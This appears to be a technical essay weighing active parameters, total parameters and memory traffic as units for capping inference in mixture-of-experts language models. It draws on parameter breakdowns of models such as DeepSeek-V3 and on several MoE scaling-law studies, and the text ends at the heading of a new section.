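# Active parameters, total parameters and memory traffic as units for capping inference in mixture-of-experts models

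## How mixture-of-experts models use their weights, and what a per-token cap would limit

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that stores many more learned numbers than it uses at any one step. Many of the largest language models with published designs are of this type. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, stores 671 billion of these numbers and uses about 37 billion of them on each piece of text that it reads or writes. In an ordinary network the two figures are the same or nearly the same. Because they differ in an MoE model, anyone who wants to limit what the model may use on each piece of text has to choose whether to count the arithmetic, the stored numbers, or the data that the hardware reads from memory. A developer who faces a limit on one of these may be able to use more of another.

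### Tokens, parameters and layers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of text that are often parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (DeepSeek-V3 has 129,280 of them). Software uses the scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the model. Almost all of them are in large matrices, and most of the model's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices.

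DeepSeek-V3 first looks up each token in a table, the input embedding, to get a vector, which is a list of 7,168 numbers. The vector then passes through 61 layers in sequence. In each layer, an attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Networks with this design are called transformers.

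A dense model has one feed-forward block per layer and runs every token through it, so it uses all its weights on every token. An MoE model replaces that block with many alternatives, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. In DeepSeek-V3, the first three layers are dense. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 routed experts, eight of which process any given token.

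### One token through an MoE layer

In each of those 58 layers, a token reaches the feed-forward stage as a vector, x. A small matrix, the router, has 256 rows of 7,168 weights, one row for each routed expert. Multiplying x by each row gives 256 scores. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the other 248 are not used for it. The number of routed experts used per token, here eight, is the model's top-k.

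Each of the eight is a complete feed-forward block, only a small one. Two of its matrices each turn the 7,168 numbers into 2,048. The expert passes one of the two results through a fixed curve, multiplies it entry by entry with the other, and uses a third matrix to turn the product back into 7,168 numbers. The shared expert does the same without any selection. The layer converts the eight winning scores into mixing weights g₁ to g₈ and adds everything up (leaving out a rescaling step):

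y = x + S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

Here S is the shared expert and E₁ to E₈ are the eight routed ones. The result y goes to the next layer, where a separate router selects from another 256 experts. There are about 410 trillion ways to pick eight experts out of 256 in a single layer, so two tokens can pass through very different sets of experts. The word "expert" is somewhat misleading, because any division of labour comes out of training and nobody assigns chemistry to one block and French to another.

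With a fixed top-k every token passes through the same number of experts, although some designs let the number vary from token to token.

### The quantities a cap could count

A model's total parameters are all of its weights. Its active parameters are the weights used to process one token. The activation ratio is active parameters divided by total parameters, and a model with a lower ratio is sparser.

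A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store fractions. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second. Each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model performs roughly two FLOPs per token for each active parameter, or about 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Attention adds more FLOPs, and their number grows with the length of the earlier text the model attends to.

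Memory traffic is the number of bytes that move from memory to the processor to produce a token. The processor must load weights from memory before it can compute with them. At one byte per weight, a single pass over DeepSeek-V3's active weights moves about 37 gigabytes. Operators reduce the traffic per token by processing tokens in batches, often from different users, so that a weight loaded once can be used for every token in the batch that needs it. But the tokens in a batch need different experts, so the traffic per token depends on the batch as well as the model, while the parameter counts depend only on the model.

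Inference, or running a trained model, has two phases. While the model reads the prompt, the hardware can process all the prompt's tokens together, so it uses each weight it fetches for many tokens, and arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The hardware has to fetch the weights again at every step, along with stored intermediate results for the earlier tokens, and unless the batch is large, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. FLOPs per token are about the same in both phases, but memory traffic per token can differ by orders of magnitude.

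### Where DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion comes from

The active count follows from the model's configuration. Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, list the size of every matrix layer by layer. One expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, which makes 44.0 million weights. An MoE layer holds 257 experts, or 11.3 billion weights, and uses nine of them, or 396 million. That is exactly the size of the feed-forward block in each of the three dense layers, so the number of feed-forward weights at work on a token is the same in all 61 layers. Attention takes another 187 million per layer. Multiplying these counts out over the whole model gives the following, in billions of parameters:

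| Component | Total | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (58 layers, 8 of 256 in use) | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared experts (58 layers) | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention (61 layers) | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Dense feed-forward blocks (3 layers) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output head | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Input embedding | 0.9 | one row |
| Sum | 671.0 | 36.6 |

The routed experts make up 97% of the stored weights but only 56% of the active ones, so the share of routed experts in use (8 of 256, about 3%) understates the activation ratio of 5.5%.

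The last row before the sum raises a small problem of definition. The embedding table has 0.9 billion weights, but a token needs only a single row of 7,168. Counting the whole table as active would bring the sum to 37.6 billion. DeepSeek's notes on the weight files give two figures. One version gives 36.6 billion active parameters including the output head, and the other gives 36.7 billion including both the head and the embedding. The layer counts support 36.6 billion but not 36.7 billion, which may be a slip for 37.6. The same notes describe an add-on module that predicts additional future tokens and has 11.5 billion weights outside the 671 billion. These differences matter little for describing the model, but a rule with a numerical limit would have to specify whether lookup tables and add-on modules count.

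### Released models

Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in 2023, stored 47 billion parameters and used 13 billion per token. Most later models use a much smaller share of their parameters per token. The counts below for these later models come from developers' own reports where possible: the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), *Kimi K3* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). *K2-Horizon*, which describes the open-source model family of that name, also gives the figures for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of model designs, supplies the counts for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and Tencent's Hy4-preview.

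| Model | Year | Total | Active | Activation ratio | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47B | 13B | 28% | Mistral AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671B | 37B | 5.5% | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 2025 | 235B | 22B | 9.4% | Raschka |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1T | 32B | 3.2% | *Kimi K2* |
| A.X K1 | 2026 | 519B | 33B | 6.4% | *A.X K1 Technical Report* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 550B | 55B | 10% | *K2-Horizon* |
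| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 2026 | 36B | 4B | 11% | *K2-Horizon* |
| Hy4-preview | 2026 | 770B | 49B | 6.4% | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | 3.7% | *Kimi K3* |

(B stands for billion, T for trillion.)

Some developers put both the total and active parameter counts in a model's name, as in 235B-A22B, but often only the total is given. The gallery lists Arcee AI's Trinity Large as a 400B model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro as 1.02T and DeepSeek V4-Pro as 1.6T. The total alone doesn't show how much computation each token takes. For closed models, usually neither number is available. *K2-Horizon* compares its model with others by activated parameters and leaves the entry for the closed GPT-5.6 Luna blank.

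Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how far off an estimate of active parameters can be. Before the technical report came out in July 2026, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave an estimate of 50 billion. The model uses 16 of its 896 routed experts per token, and 16/896 of its 2.8 trillion total parameters is exactly 50 billion, so the estimate probably came from that fraction. The true figure is 104 billion. Moonshot's model card lists 93 layers, one of them dense, and experts that work on a compressed vector of 3,584 numbers with an inner width of 3,072. If each expert has the usual three matrices, the 16 routed experts come to about 49 billion weights over the 92 MoE layers. That would leave about 55 billion, more than half of the active parameters, in parts that run on every token, such as attention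 and the two shared experts in each layer.

Kimi K3 activates under 2% of its routed experts, and Moonshot presents it as a step towards greater sparsity. But its activation ratio is slightly higher than that of its predecessor, Kimi K2, and its active parameter count is more than three times as high. A regulator who tracked the share of experts in use would conclude that the model had become more economical, even though the computation per token had tripled.

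### Why anyone would cap inference

The case for limiting inference starts from the observation that more computation at deployment raises capability. A model does better on many tasks when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produces many attempts and keeps the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws on earlier estimates that ten times more computation at inference often helps as much as three to ten times more in pre-training, the long first stage of training. He suggests a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of computation at inference counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference computation would then perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

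The rule is rough, and Ord does not claim it holds everywhere. Extra inference helps most on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computation adds nothing. In 2025 he thought developers were raising those plateaus quickly, and cited OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computation as the small o1-mini.

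The main legal instruments surveyed in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) set thresholds for training compute and attach no obligation to inference. The EU AI Act presumes a systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP. The UK's emerging, non-statutory framework uses comparable benchmarks. Under these instruments, a developer can stay below the training threshold and make up the difference at deployment. The survey does not cover the laws of individual US states, so it does not rule out rules on inference elsewhere. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed a legal cap on inference computation alongside one on training.

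Commercial providers already impose another kind of limit by metering every request and holding customers to quotas. Ansari reviewed the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four do both. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute, while its highest standard tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens per minute. OpenAI limited both requests and tokens, per minute and per day, across six customer tiers. With each answer, providers also return counts of input and output tokens and, for reasoning models, reasoning tokens. The companies built these systems to bill customers, prevent abuse and share out scarce hardware, but Ansari argues that a regulator could use them without waiting for new technology.

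Quotas work on customers because the provider enforces them. They work much less well on a provider that wants to evade a rule. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms and finds none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and rate limiting is one of only three rated as partial. No quota applies to someone who runs downloaded weights on private hardware.

The quotas also count tokens without regard to how much computation each one takes. A million tokens from Kimi K3 take about 26 times as much arithmetic in the weights as a million from K2-Horizon's 36B-A4B model. Providers partly offset this difference by setting separate limits for each model, but they do so for commercial reasons, and the limits don't show customers how much computation each token takes. The most direct evidence for an MoE model would be a log of which experts processed each request. Ansari includes such logs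 among the twenty mechanisms, as a way to identify what kind of work a deployment is doing. Every MoE model generates this information as it runs, but none of the four providers discloses it, and Ansari estimates that the mechanism is two to three years from use.

### Per-token spending and the number of tokens

What a model spends on a task is the amount per token multiplied by the number of tokens:

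spending on a task = spending per token × number of tokens

A per-token cap limits the amount used for each token, but not the number of tokens. At DeepSeek-V3's 74 billion FLOPs per token, a task of 1,000 tokens takes 74 trillion operations in the weights, and a task of a million tokens takes a thousand times that. Both comply with the same cap on active FLOPs per token. A model with a tenth of the active parameters that writes ten times as much text uses about as much compute as the larger one. Most of the gains that Ord describes come from longer reasoning and repeated attempts, which use more tokens, so a per-token cap alone would not limit them.

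A per-token cap on active parameters is still attractive because it avoids Ord's objection to extending the training thresholds to deployment, which is that they aim to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects. Total inference computation depends on how somebody uses a model, so the same weights could be above a combined threshold one day and below it the next. The number of active parameters, at least where the top-k is fixed, is a property of the model, as its training computation is, and an inspector can calculate it from the configuration file as above. The number of tokens does depend on use, but quotas of the kind that providers already enforce could limit it. Together, the two limits would bound the computation used for a task. However, the per-token cap is useful only if the number of active parameters is related to what the model can achieve on each token.

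### The fixed-number test

That condition suggests comparing units by what capability a developer can still gain when the counted number is fixed but they are free to change everything else.

Better data or training methods would improve a model whether the cap counts parameters, FLOPs or bytes. Ansari estimates that the training computation needed for a given level of capability falls by roughly a factor of three per year on the most demanding benchmarks. The units differ in how much a developer gains by using more of something the cap does not count, and in how expensive that something is.

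If a law capped active parameters at DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion and didn't limit the total, Kimi K2 would comply with 32 billion active, although it stores about 50% more weights than DeepSeek-V3. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion active, would not comply. If the law instead capped total parameters at DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, Nemotron 3 Ultra would comply with 550 billion and Kimi K2 would not. A developer under the cap on total parameters could also take DeepSeek-V3's design and send each token to 16 routed experts instead of eight, which would raise the active count from about 37 billion to 57 billion without adding any experts. Under a cap on memory traffic, the developer might try weight reuse, which means running the same weights several times on one token. If the hardware can hold those weights close to the processor between runs, the extra runs add arithmetic but very little memory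 traffic.

All of these changes are technically possible, but they are loopholes only if they make a model more capable. Sending each token to more experts than the model used in training may not improve it much, and hundreds of billions of extra weights are useless if capability depends only on the active ones. The best evidence on whether total weights also matter comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

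## Whether capability follows active or total parameters

Under the fixed-number test, a cap on active parameters is weak if storing more weights makes a model much more capable, and a cap on total parameters is weak if using more of the stored weights does. Since 2022, researchers have trained well over a thousand small MoE models to measure these effects, mostly to find cheaper designs. They found that both counts affect capability, but the formulas fitted to their results give different trade-offs between the two at the size of current models. Some evidence suggests that a low active count hurts reasoning more than factual recall.

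Most of these studies measure pretraining loss. Researchers take text that the model did not see in training, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms. A fall of 0.1 in the loss means that the model gives the correct tokens about 10% more probability, on a geometric average. For dense models the loss follows a simple formula quite closely:

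L = a/N^α + b/D^β + ε

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other letters to the results of training runs. The constant ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since text is partly unpredictable. An MoE model has two candidates for N, the total and active parameter counts, and the studies differ in how they include the active count, Nₐ.

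### Why training budgets matter to the comparison

Training takes about 6 × Nₐ × D FLOPs, two per active parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. So with the same training budget, a model with half the active parameters of another can train on twice as many tokens, and some of its advantage will come from the extra data.

Clark and colleagues, in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), found that MoE models generally beat dense ones but that the advantage shrank as the models grew. They had trained every model on the same amount of data. Ludziejewski and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), attributed the shrinking advantage partly to that choice. When they let training length and expert size vary, they found that MoE models stayed ahead at any compute budget.

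Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same explanation in *Towards Greater Leverage* and measured how much more training data MoE models need. By their fitted formulas, the optimal amount of data for 10²⁰ FLOP of training compute is about 22 billion tokens for a dense model and about 34 billion for an MoE model, which does a third less arithmetic per token. A fixed dataset therefore leaves the MoE model undertrained.

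A regulator who caps inference does not control the training budget. The most useful comparison for a cap on active parameters holds computation per token and training tokens fixed and varies only total parameters. For a cap on total parameters, the most useful comparison holds total parameters and training tokens fixed and varies active parameters, even though training a model with more active parameters then takes more compute. Studies that equalise training compute understate what a developer can gain by raising the active count, because they train the model with more active parameters on fewer tokens.

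### Adding experts without adding computation

In a study of over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, Tian and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group ran the comparison needed to assess a cap on active parameters. They fixed the number and size of the experts that process each token and varied the total number of experts available to the router from 2 to 256. The share of experts in use therefore ranged from 100%, as in a dense model, down to 0.8%. At every training budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, loss fell as this share fell, and was lowest at 0.8%. Models with the same training budget also used the same FLOPs per token, so they trained on the same number of tokens, and the whole gain came from weights that a count of active parameters excludes.

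They express the gain as efficiency leverage:

EL = C_dense / C_MoE

Leverage is the training compute that a dense design needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute that an MoE design needs to reach the same loss. At a leverage of 7, the dense design needs seven times as much. When both train on the same number of tokens, leverage is also roughly the ratio of their FLOPs per token, so the MoE model performs about as well as a dense model that does seven times as much arithmetic on each token.

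The law they fitted for leverage is, with the signs rearranged and a negligible term left out:

EL = (A + 0.0163)^(−x), where x = 0.0761 log C − 1.23 + 0.117 log G − 0.0167 (log G)²

A is the share of experts in use, including shared ones, and C is the training compute. G is granularity, twice the width of the model's vectors divided by the inner width of an expert, so a higher G means more and smaller experts. The constants reproduce the published predictions with a base-10 logarithm for C and a base-2 logarithm for G. Under this law, leverage grows with C, so the active parameter count becomes a worse guide to capability as training compute increases.

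Because of the added 0.0163, adding experts brings diminishing returns. At 10²² FLOP and a granularity of 12, a model that uses a third of its experts has a leverage of 2.0. Having ten times as many experts, with the same number in use, raises leverage to 7.0. Another tenfold increase raises it only to 12.8, and no number of experts can raise it above 14.5. Under this law, a cap on active parameters therefore does eventually limit capability, however many experts are added. But the ceiling comes partly from the shape of the formula, which Tian and colleagues adopted from Clark, and they trained no model that used less than 0.8% of its experts, so the experiments do not establish where the ceiling is.

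To test the law beyond the budgets they had fitted, Tian and colleagues trained a larger pair of models, one MoE and one dense, on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, stores 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion per token, while the dense model has 6.1 billion. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and over a large set of benchmarks the MoE model averaged 45.5 against 44.0. A cap of one billion active parameters would allow the MoE model and forbid a dense model that is no better. Total parameters are also a poor guide to capability for this pair, because the MoE model stores almost three times as many for about the same result.

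### Formulas that contain both counts

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, written mostly at Apple, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained MoE models with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. They varied sparsity, which they define as the share of experts that a token does not use, from 0 to 98%. With the training budget fixed and no limit on total parameters, loss fell steadily as sparsity rose, and the best model at each higher level of sparsity had more total parameters and fewer active ones.

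With the total fixed as well, they found that an intermediate level of sparsity was best. For most training budgets, models of up to about 500 million parameters did best when dense. For the largest models, the best sparsity approached 100%. For a given total, a bigger training budget generally lowered the best sparsity. (The paper's main text and appendix agree on this, though one line in its closing summary reverses it.) A developer under a cap on total parameters would therefore have a reason to move towards denser models, which use more computation per token, as training budgets grew.

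Their fitted law, with p for the share of experts in use, is:

L = 0.94 + 5,456/D^0.395 + 16,613/N^0.596 + 0.460 p^0.167 + 17.26/(p^0.160 N^0.160)

In the last term, the loss falls as p times N grows, and that product is a rough stand-in for the active parameters. The term before it raises the loss as the model becomes denser. The law's reported R², the fraction of the variation in the results that it accounts for, was 99% on the runs used for fitting but only 68% on held-out test runs at 98% sparsity. Kimi K3 has about 98% sparsity, where this law is least reliable.

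Zhao, Fu and colleagues at Tencent ran 446 experiments for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025). They used 268 to fit the law, 88 to validate it, and the other 90, on small models, to observe the effect of the number of active experts. The models used for fitting had between 133 million and 3.4 billion total parameters, of which 30 million to 2.2 billion were active, and trained on 10 to 50 billion tokens. The models used for validation had up to 9 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens.

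They built the formula one factor at a time, so it is possible to see what each adds. A formula with only total parameters and training tokens missed the measured loss by 0.0180 on average. Including active parameters cut the error to 0.0125. The number of active experts brought it to 0.0083, and the proportion of those that are shared experts brought it to 0.0059. Total parameters alone are therefore not enough, even in a formula fitted for the purpose. With the two expert settings at their best values, the final law reduces to:

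L ≈ 1.82 + 27,129/D^0.469 + 39.7/N^0.238 + 31.1/Nₐ^0.238 + 0.073 Nₐ/N

Total and active parameters have the same exponent and similar constants in the law. Increasing either count reduces only its own term in the loss, so if a cap holds Nₐ fixed, adding experts does not reduce the term 31.1/Nₐ^0.238.

The last term raises the loss when a large share of the weights is active, so for any total there is an active count that minimizes the loss. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that count is 148 billion, or 22% of the weights, four times the 37 billion the model uses. Most of the benefit comes below that count. A developer who stops once activating another 1% of the weights lowers the loss by less than 0.005 would activate about 34 billion, close to what DeepSeek chose.

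The finding that there is a best active count may depend on how Zhao and colleagues varied Nₐ. To change it alone, they made the experts larger and reduced their number, which takes away some of the advantage of having many experts to combine. They point out that loss generally falls when a developer raises the active count in the more natural way, by sending each token to more experts.

### The study in which total parameters fit better

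The most direct evidence that capability follows total parameters seems to come from Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on 9 billion tokens each and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the loss. Total parameters alone gave an R² of 0.926, compared with 0.641 for active parameters alone. They conclude that total parameters are the dominant predictor.

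This kind of statistic depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The study combined seven core sizes (network width and depth) with nine expert settings, from 2 of 32 experts active to 16 of 256. A larger core raises both parameter counts by the same factor, up to 34 across the seven sizes. The expert settings change the total count by a further factor of 7 but the active count by only 2.9, because attention always runs and four of the nine settings use only two experts. The total count was therefore more likely to track the loss, because it varied more.

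That difference in range explains only a small part of the gap. The law that Liew and colleagues settle on, with E for the number of experts and k for the top-k, is:

L ∝ N^(−0.052) × E^0.023 × k^(−0.018)

If all 63 combinations of core and expert setting followed this law exactly, total parameters alone would have an R² of about 0.95 and active parameters alone about 0.93. The published R² for active parameters is far lower, at 0.641. The fit may not have used the full grid, since that would run from 14 million to 3.3 billion parameters and the stated range starts at 30 million. If the larger cores appeared mainly with few experts and the smaller ones with many, models with similar totals would have very different active counts, and the active count would look like a poor predictor. The paper does not list the individual runs, so this is a guess. Either way, the gap between the published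 R² of 0.926 for total parameters and 0.641 for active parameters is weak support for capping total parameters.

The law gives total and active parameters nearly equal weight. In a model with 32 experts per layer that sends each token to two of them, increasing the number of experts to 256 without changing the core or the two experts per token raises total parameters sevenfold, leaves active parameters unchanged and lowers the loss by 5.2%. Returning to 32 experts and enlarging the core sevenfold then keeps the total at its new level, raises active parameters sevenfold and lowers the loss by another 4.7%. The study covered the expert settings used in both steps.

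The other regressions support the same conclusion. Once a formula also includes the number of experts and the top-k, it fits about as well with active parameters (R² of 0.981) as with total parameters (0.985).

The authors also use active parameters to explain why increasing E raises the loss. A model that uses 8 of its 128 experts and one that uses 16 of 256 both activate one expert in sixteen. But with the same total parameters, the model with 256 experts must have a smaller core, and in the study's designs its share of active parameters is 8.2% rather than 10%. In further runs on 9 to 50 billion tokens, the model with 128 experts was consistently better.

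Models with the same total and active parameter counts can still differ in loss. Liew and colleagues held both counts fixed and varied only how finely they divided the experts. The worst design's loss was 1.7% higher than the best design's, while differences between random seeds were about 0.4%.

### Tenfold increases in one count

The four laws can be compared on one example, a model that has 300 million parameters and uses 100 million per token. A developer first raises the total to 3 billion without changing the active count, and then raises the active count to 1 billion without changing the total. All three models train on the same number of tokens, so the final model takes ten times as much training compute as the other two.

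| Law | Total ×10, active fixed | Active ×10, total fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | loss falls by 0.23 | loss falls by 0.16 |
| Zhao and colleagues | loss falls by 0.18 | loss falls by 0.14 |
| Liew and colleagues | loss falls by 6.2% | loss falls by 5.5% |
| Tian and colleagues | equivalent dense compute ×3.5 | equivalent dense compute ×3 |

(These are calculations from the published constants. The row for Liew and colleagues goes from 32 to 368 experts and back, slightly beyond their largest setting. The row for Tian and colleagues starts from a training budget of 10²² FLOP with a granularity of 12.)

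In every row, raising either active or total parameters helps, and raising the total helps a little more. The studies used different data, so the sizes of the effects are only roughly comparable. If only active parameters were capped, the developer of a small model could still get more than half of the improvement that comes from growing both counts tenfold.

The gain from more active parameters depends on the training budget. Under Tian and colleagues' law, if the model with 1 billion active parameters were limited to the same 10²² training FLOP as the others, its leverage would drop from 7.0 to 2.0 and it would be worse than the sparser model instead of better. Only a developer who can pay for the extra training gets the gain in the right-hand column.

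Applying the laws to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 means extrapolating far beyond their data. Under the law of Zhao and colleagues, raising the total tenfold to 6.7 trillion parameters while keeping 37 billion active lowers the loss by 0.029. This is much less than the 0.18 above, but gains from any kind of scaling are smaller at this size. A developer would get the same reduction by making the whole model 2.4 times as large, with 89 billion active parameters and 1.6 trillion in total. With no limit on the total, and still with 37 billion active parameters, the developer could match a model 9.6 times as large in both counts, with about 350 billion active. Under the law of Abnar and colleagues, the tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.08.

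In the reverse case, total parameters stay at 671 billion and active parameters rise from 37 billion to 370 billion. The loss barely changes, falling by 0.003 on the Tencent law and rising by 0.005 on Apple's, because each law contains a term that penalises dense models. On the Tencent law, the developer does better to stop at 148 billion active parameters, which lowers the loss by 0.014, as much as making the original model 1.5 times as large in both active and total parameters. Taken at face value, these figures favour a cap on total parameters, because a developer can gain less by raising active parameters under that cap than by raising total parameters under a cap on active ones.

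The figures for denser models are the least trustworthy, though, because they depend on penalty terms that may reflect how the researchers made their models denser. The laws also disagree on a simpler case, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to send each token to 16 routed experts instead of eight. The law of Zhao and colleagues predicts an improvement of 0.001, well below its average error. The law of Liew and colleagues, which has no such penalty, predicts that loss falls by 1.2% and keeps falling as the number of routed experts per token rises.

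All of these laws rest on small models. DeepSeek-V3 has about 75 times as many parameters as the largest model Zhao and colleagues used for validation, and the 6.7-trillion-parameter version has about 750 times as many. Liew and colleagues stopped at 3 billion parameters. The leverage law comes from budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and only one pair of models supports extending it to 10²² FLOP. A small error in an exponent has little effect on predictions within the fitted range but a large effect on predictions for models several hundred times larger.

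Later work on larger grids has not settled on one count either. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained over 670 MoE models on budgets of 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They treated FLOPs per token, active parameters and total parameters as separate quantities, representing computation, access to weights and storage. Three of their designs used almost the same FLOPs per token but ranged from 5.3 to 10.0 billion total parameters. They also found that the range of designs with nearly the lowest loss widens as the training budget grows. If this trend continues, a cap on one count that pushes developers away from their preferred design will raise their models' loss by less at larger scales.

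### A theory in which the active count governs

A mathematical result from April 2026 appears to support active parameters. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, studies how closely an MoE transformer can approximate a smooth function. Under his assumptions, there is a network whose squared error is at most a constant times

min{ Nₐ^(−2β/d), M^(−2β/d) }

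Here β measures how smooth the function is, d is the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, and M is the number of experts. More active parameters or more experts can reduce the error, and the smaller of the two terms sets the bound. In a real model such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and 256 routed experts per layer, the active term is far smaller. Apart from the constant, adding experts would not improve the bound until they outnumbered the active parameters.

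For a model that learns from n examples, the paper gives a further bound, up to logarithmic factors:

expected squared error ≲ Nₐ^(−2β/d) + Nₐ/n + T ℓ k log(eM/k)/n

T is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the text, k the number of experts selected (the top-k) and e the base of natural logarithms. The formula does not include total parameters. It includes the number of experts only inside a logarithm, and increasing that number makes the result worse, because more experts create more possible routes and the data must rule out more bad ones. With eight experts in use, going from 256 experts to 2,560 raises the last term by about half. Taken as a description of real models, the formula would imply that extra experts are slightly harmful.

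Tian's experiments contradict that reading, but not the theorem. An upper bound guarantees that the error need not be worse than a certain amount, and real models can be much better. Zoubeirou a Mayaki calls the results a conservative baseline and says that stronger gains must come from things the worst case leaves out, such as how routing adapts to the data. The theorem also concerns squared error on smooth functions, which is quite different from predicting the next token. Justifying a cap on active parameters requires evidence that a model with few of them cannot become much more capable, and an upper bound on error doesn't show that.

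### Recall and reasoning

Loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, so it can hide differences between tasks. Total parameters can be expected to matter more for recall, and active parameters more for reasoning. A model completing a sentence about the capital of a small country mostly needs to have stored the fact, and it may not matter that the weights storing it are idle for almost all other tokens. A model working out the next step of a proof has to process information already in the text, and only its active weights can do that.

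Jelassi and colleagues made this argument in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024). They proved that no number of experts of a given width can solve certain graph problems, although a slightly wider dense model can. In their experiments, adding experts while holding active parameters fixed kept improving memorisation, but reasoning levelled off. MoE models also did worse than dense models with the same total parameters on tasks that need complex reasoning. The theorem is more useful for an active cap than the scaling laws are, because it identifies problems that a developer cannot solve by adding experts. But it covers only networks that don't write out intermediate steps, and the problems are artificial.

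Abnar and colleagues looked for the same split by comparing models with equal pretraining loss but different sparsity. Sparsity made no clear difference on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, where the loss predicted the score. Denser models did somewhat better on reading comprehension, which involves answering questions about a given passage. The researchers suggest that the sparser models do too little computation per token for such tasks, but say this needs further analysis and that the scale of their experiments may have distorted the results.

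In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Nakamura and colleagues also found that, among models with the same training loss, those with more active computation reasoned more accurately, while memorisation improved with total parameters. Reasoning also depended on the number of training tokens per parameter, so adding experts without adding data may improve a model's knowledge but do little for its reasoning.

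Ling-mini-beta and its dense partner make a useful test because their losses nearly match, but the dense model has seven times as many active parameters. If reasoning followed the active count, the dense model should win clearly on reasoning tasks. It does so on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks that mostly take several steps, where it scores 48.0 against 35.7, the MoE model's largest deficit on any of the benchmarks. It is also slightly ahead on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with 59.2 against 58.0. But the MoE model leads on the harder MATH benchmark by 29.8 to 23.7 and on a test of multi-step logic by 61.3 to 55.6. It also leads by more than two points on both reading comprehension tests, where Abnar's results suggest the dense model should do better. Its larger total parameter count ought to help most on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but it leads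 there by only two points. One pair of models can't settle the question, but the division between recall and reasoning is much less clear here than in the experiments designed to find it.

If reasoning depends more on active parameters and knowledge more on total parameters, a cap on active parameters limits reasoning more than knowledge. A developer could still add facts by adding experts or lookup memories, which are tables of learned weights that need almost no arithmetic. A cap on total parameters limits knowledge more directly, but a developer could still gain some reasoning ability by raising the number of active parameters.

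The limit on reasoning also applies to each token separately, so a model that writes out its steps can spread the work over many tokens. Abnar and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with dense models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series, and one MoE model from the same series. They controlled the length of the answers by giving the models worked examples of different lengths. Accuracy rose roughly in line with answer length. The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 20% to 70%, but the smallest improved only from 1% to 5%, so a model needs a certain size before extra steps help much. The MoE model gained more accuracy per additional word than the dense models' results would predict for its number of active parameters.

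That result comes from a single MoE model, and Nakamura and colleagues found that extra computation at test time did not remove the disadvantage of sparser models. Even so, a developer held to a fixed number of active parameters could recover part of the lost reasoning ability by letting the model generate more tokens, because a per-token cap does not limit output length.

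## Active FLOPs per token as the unit

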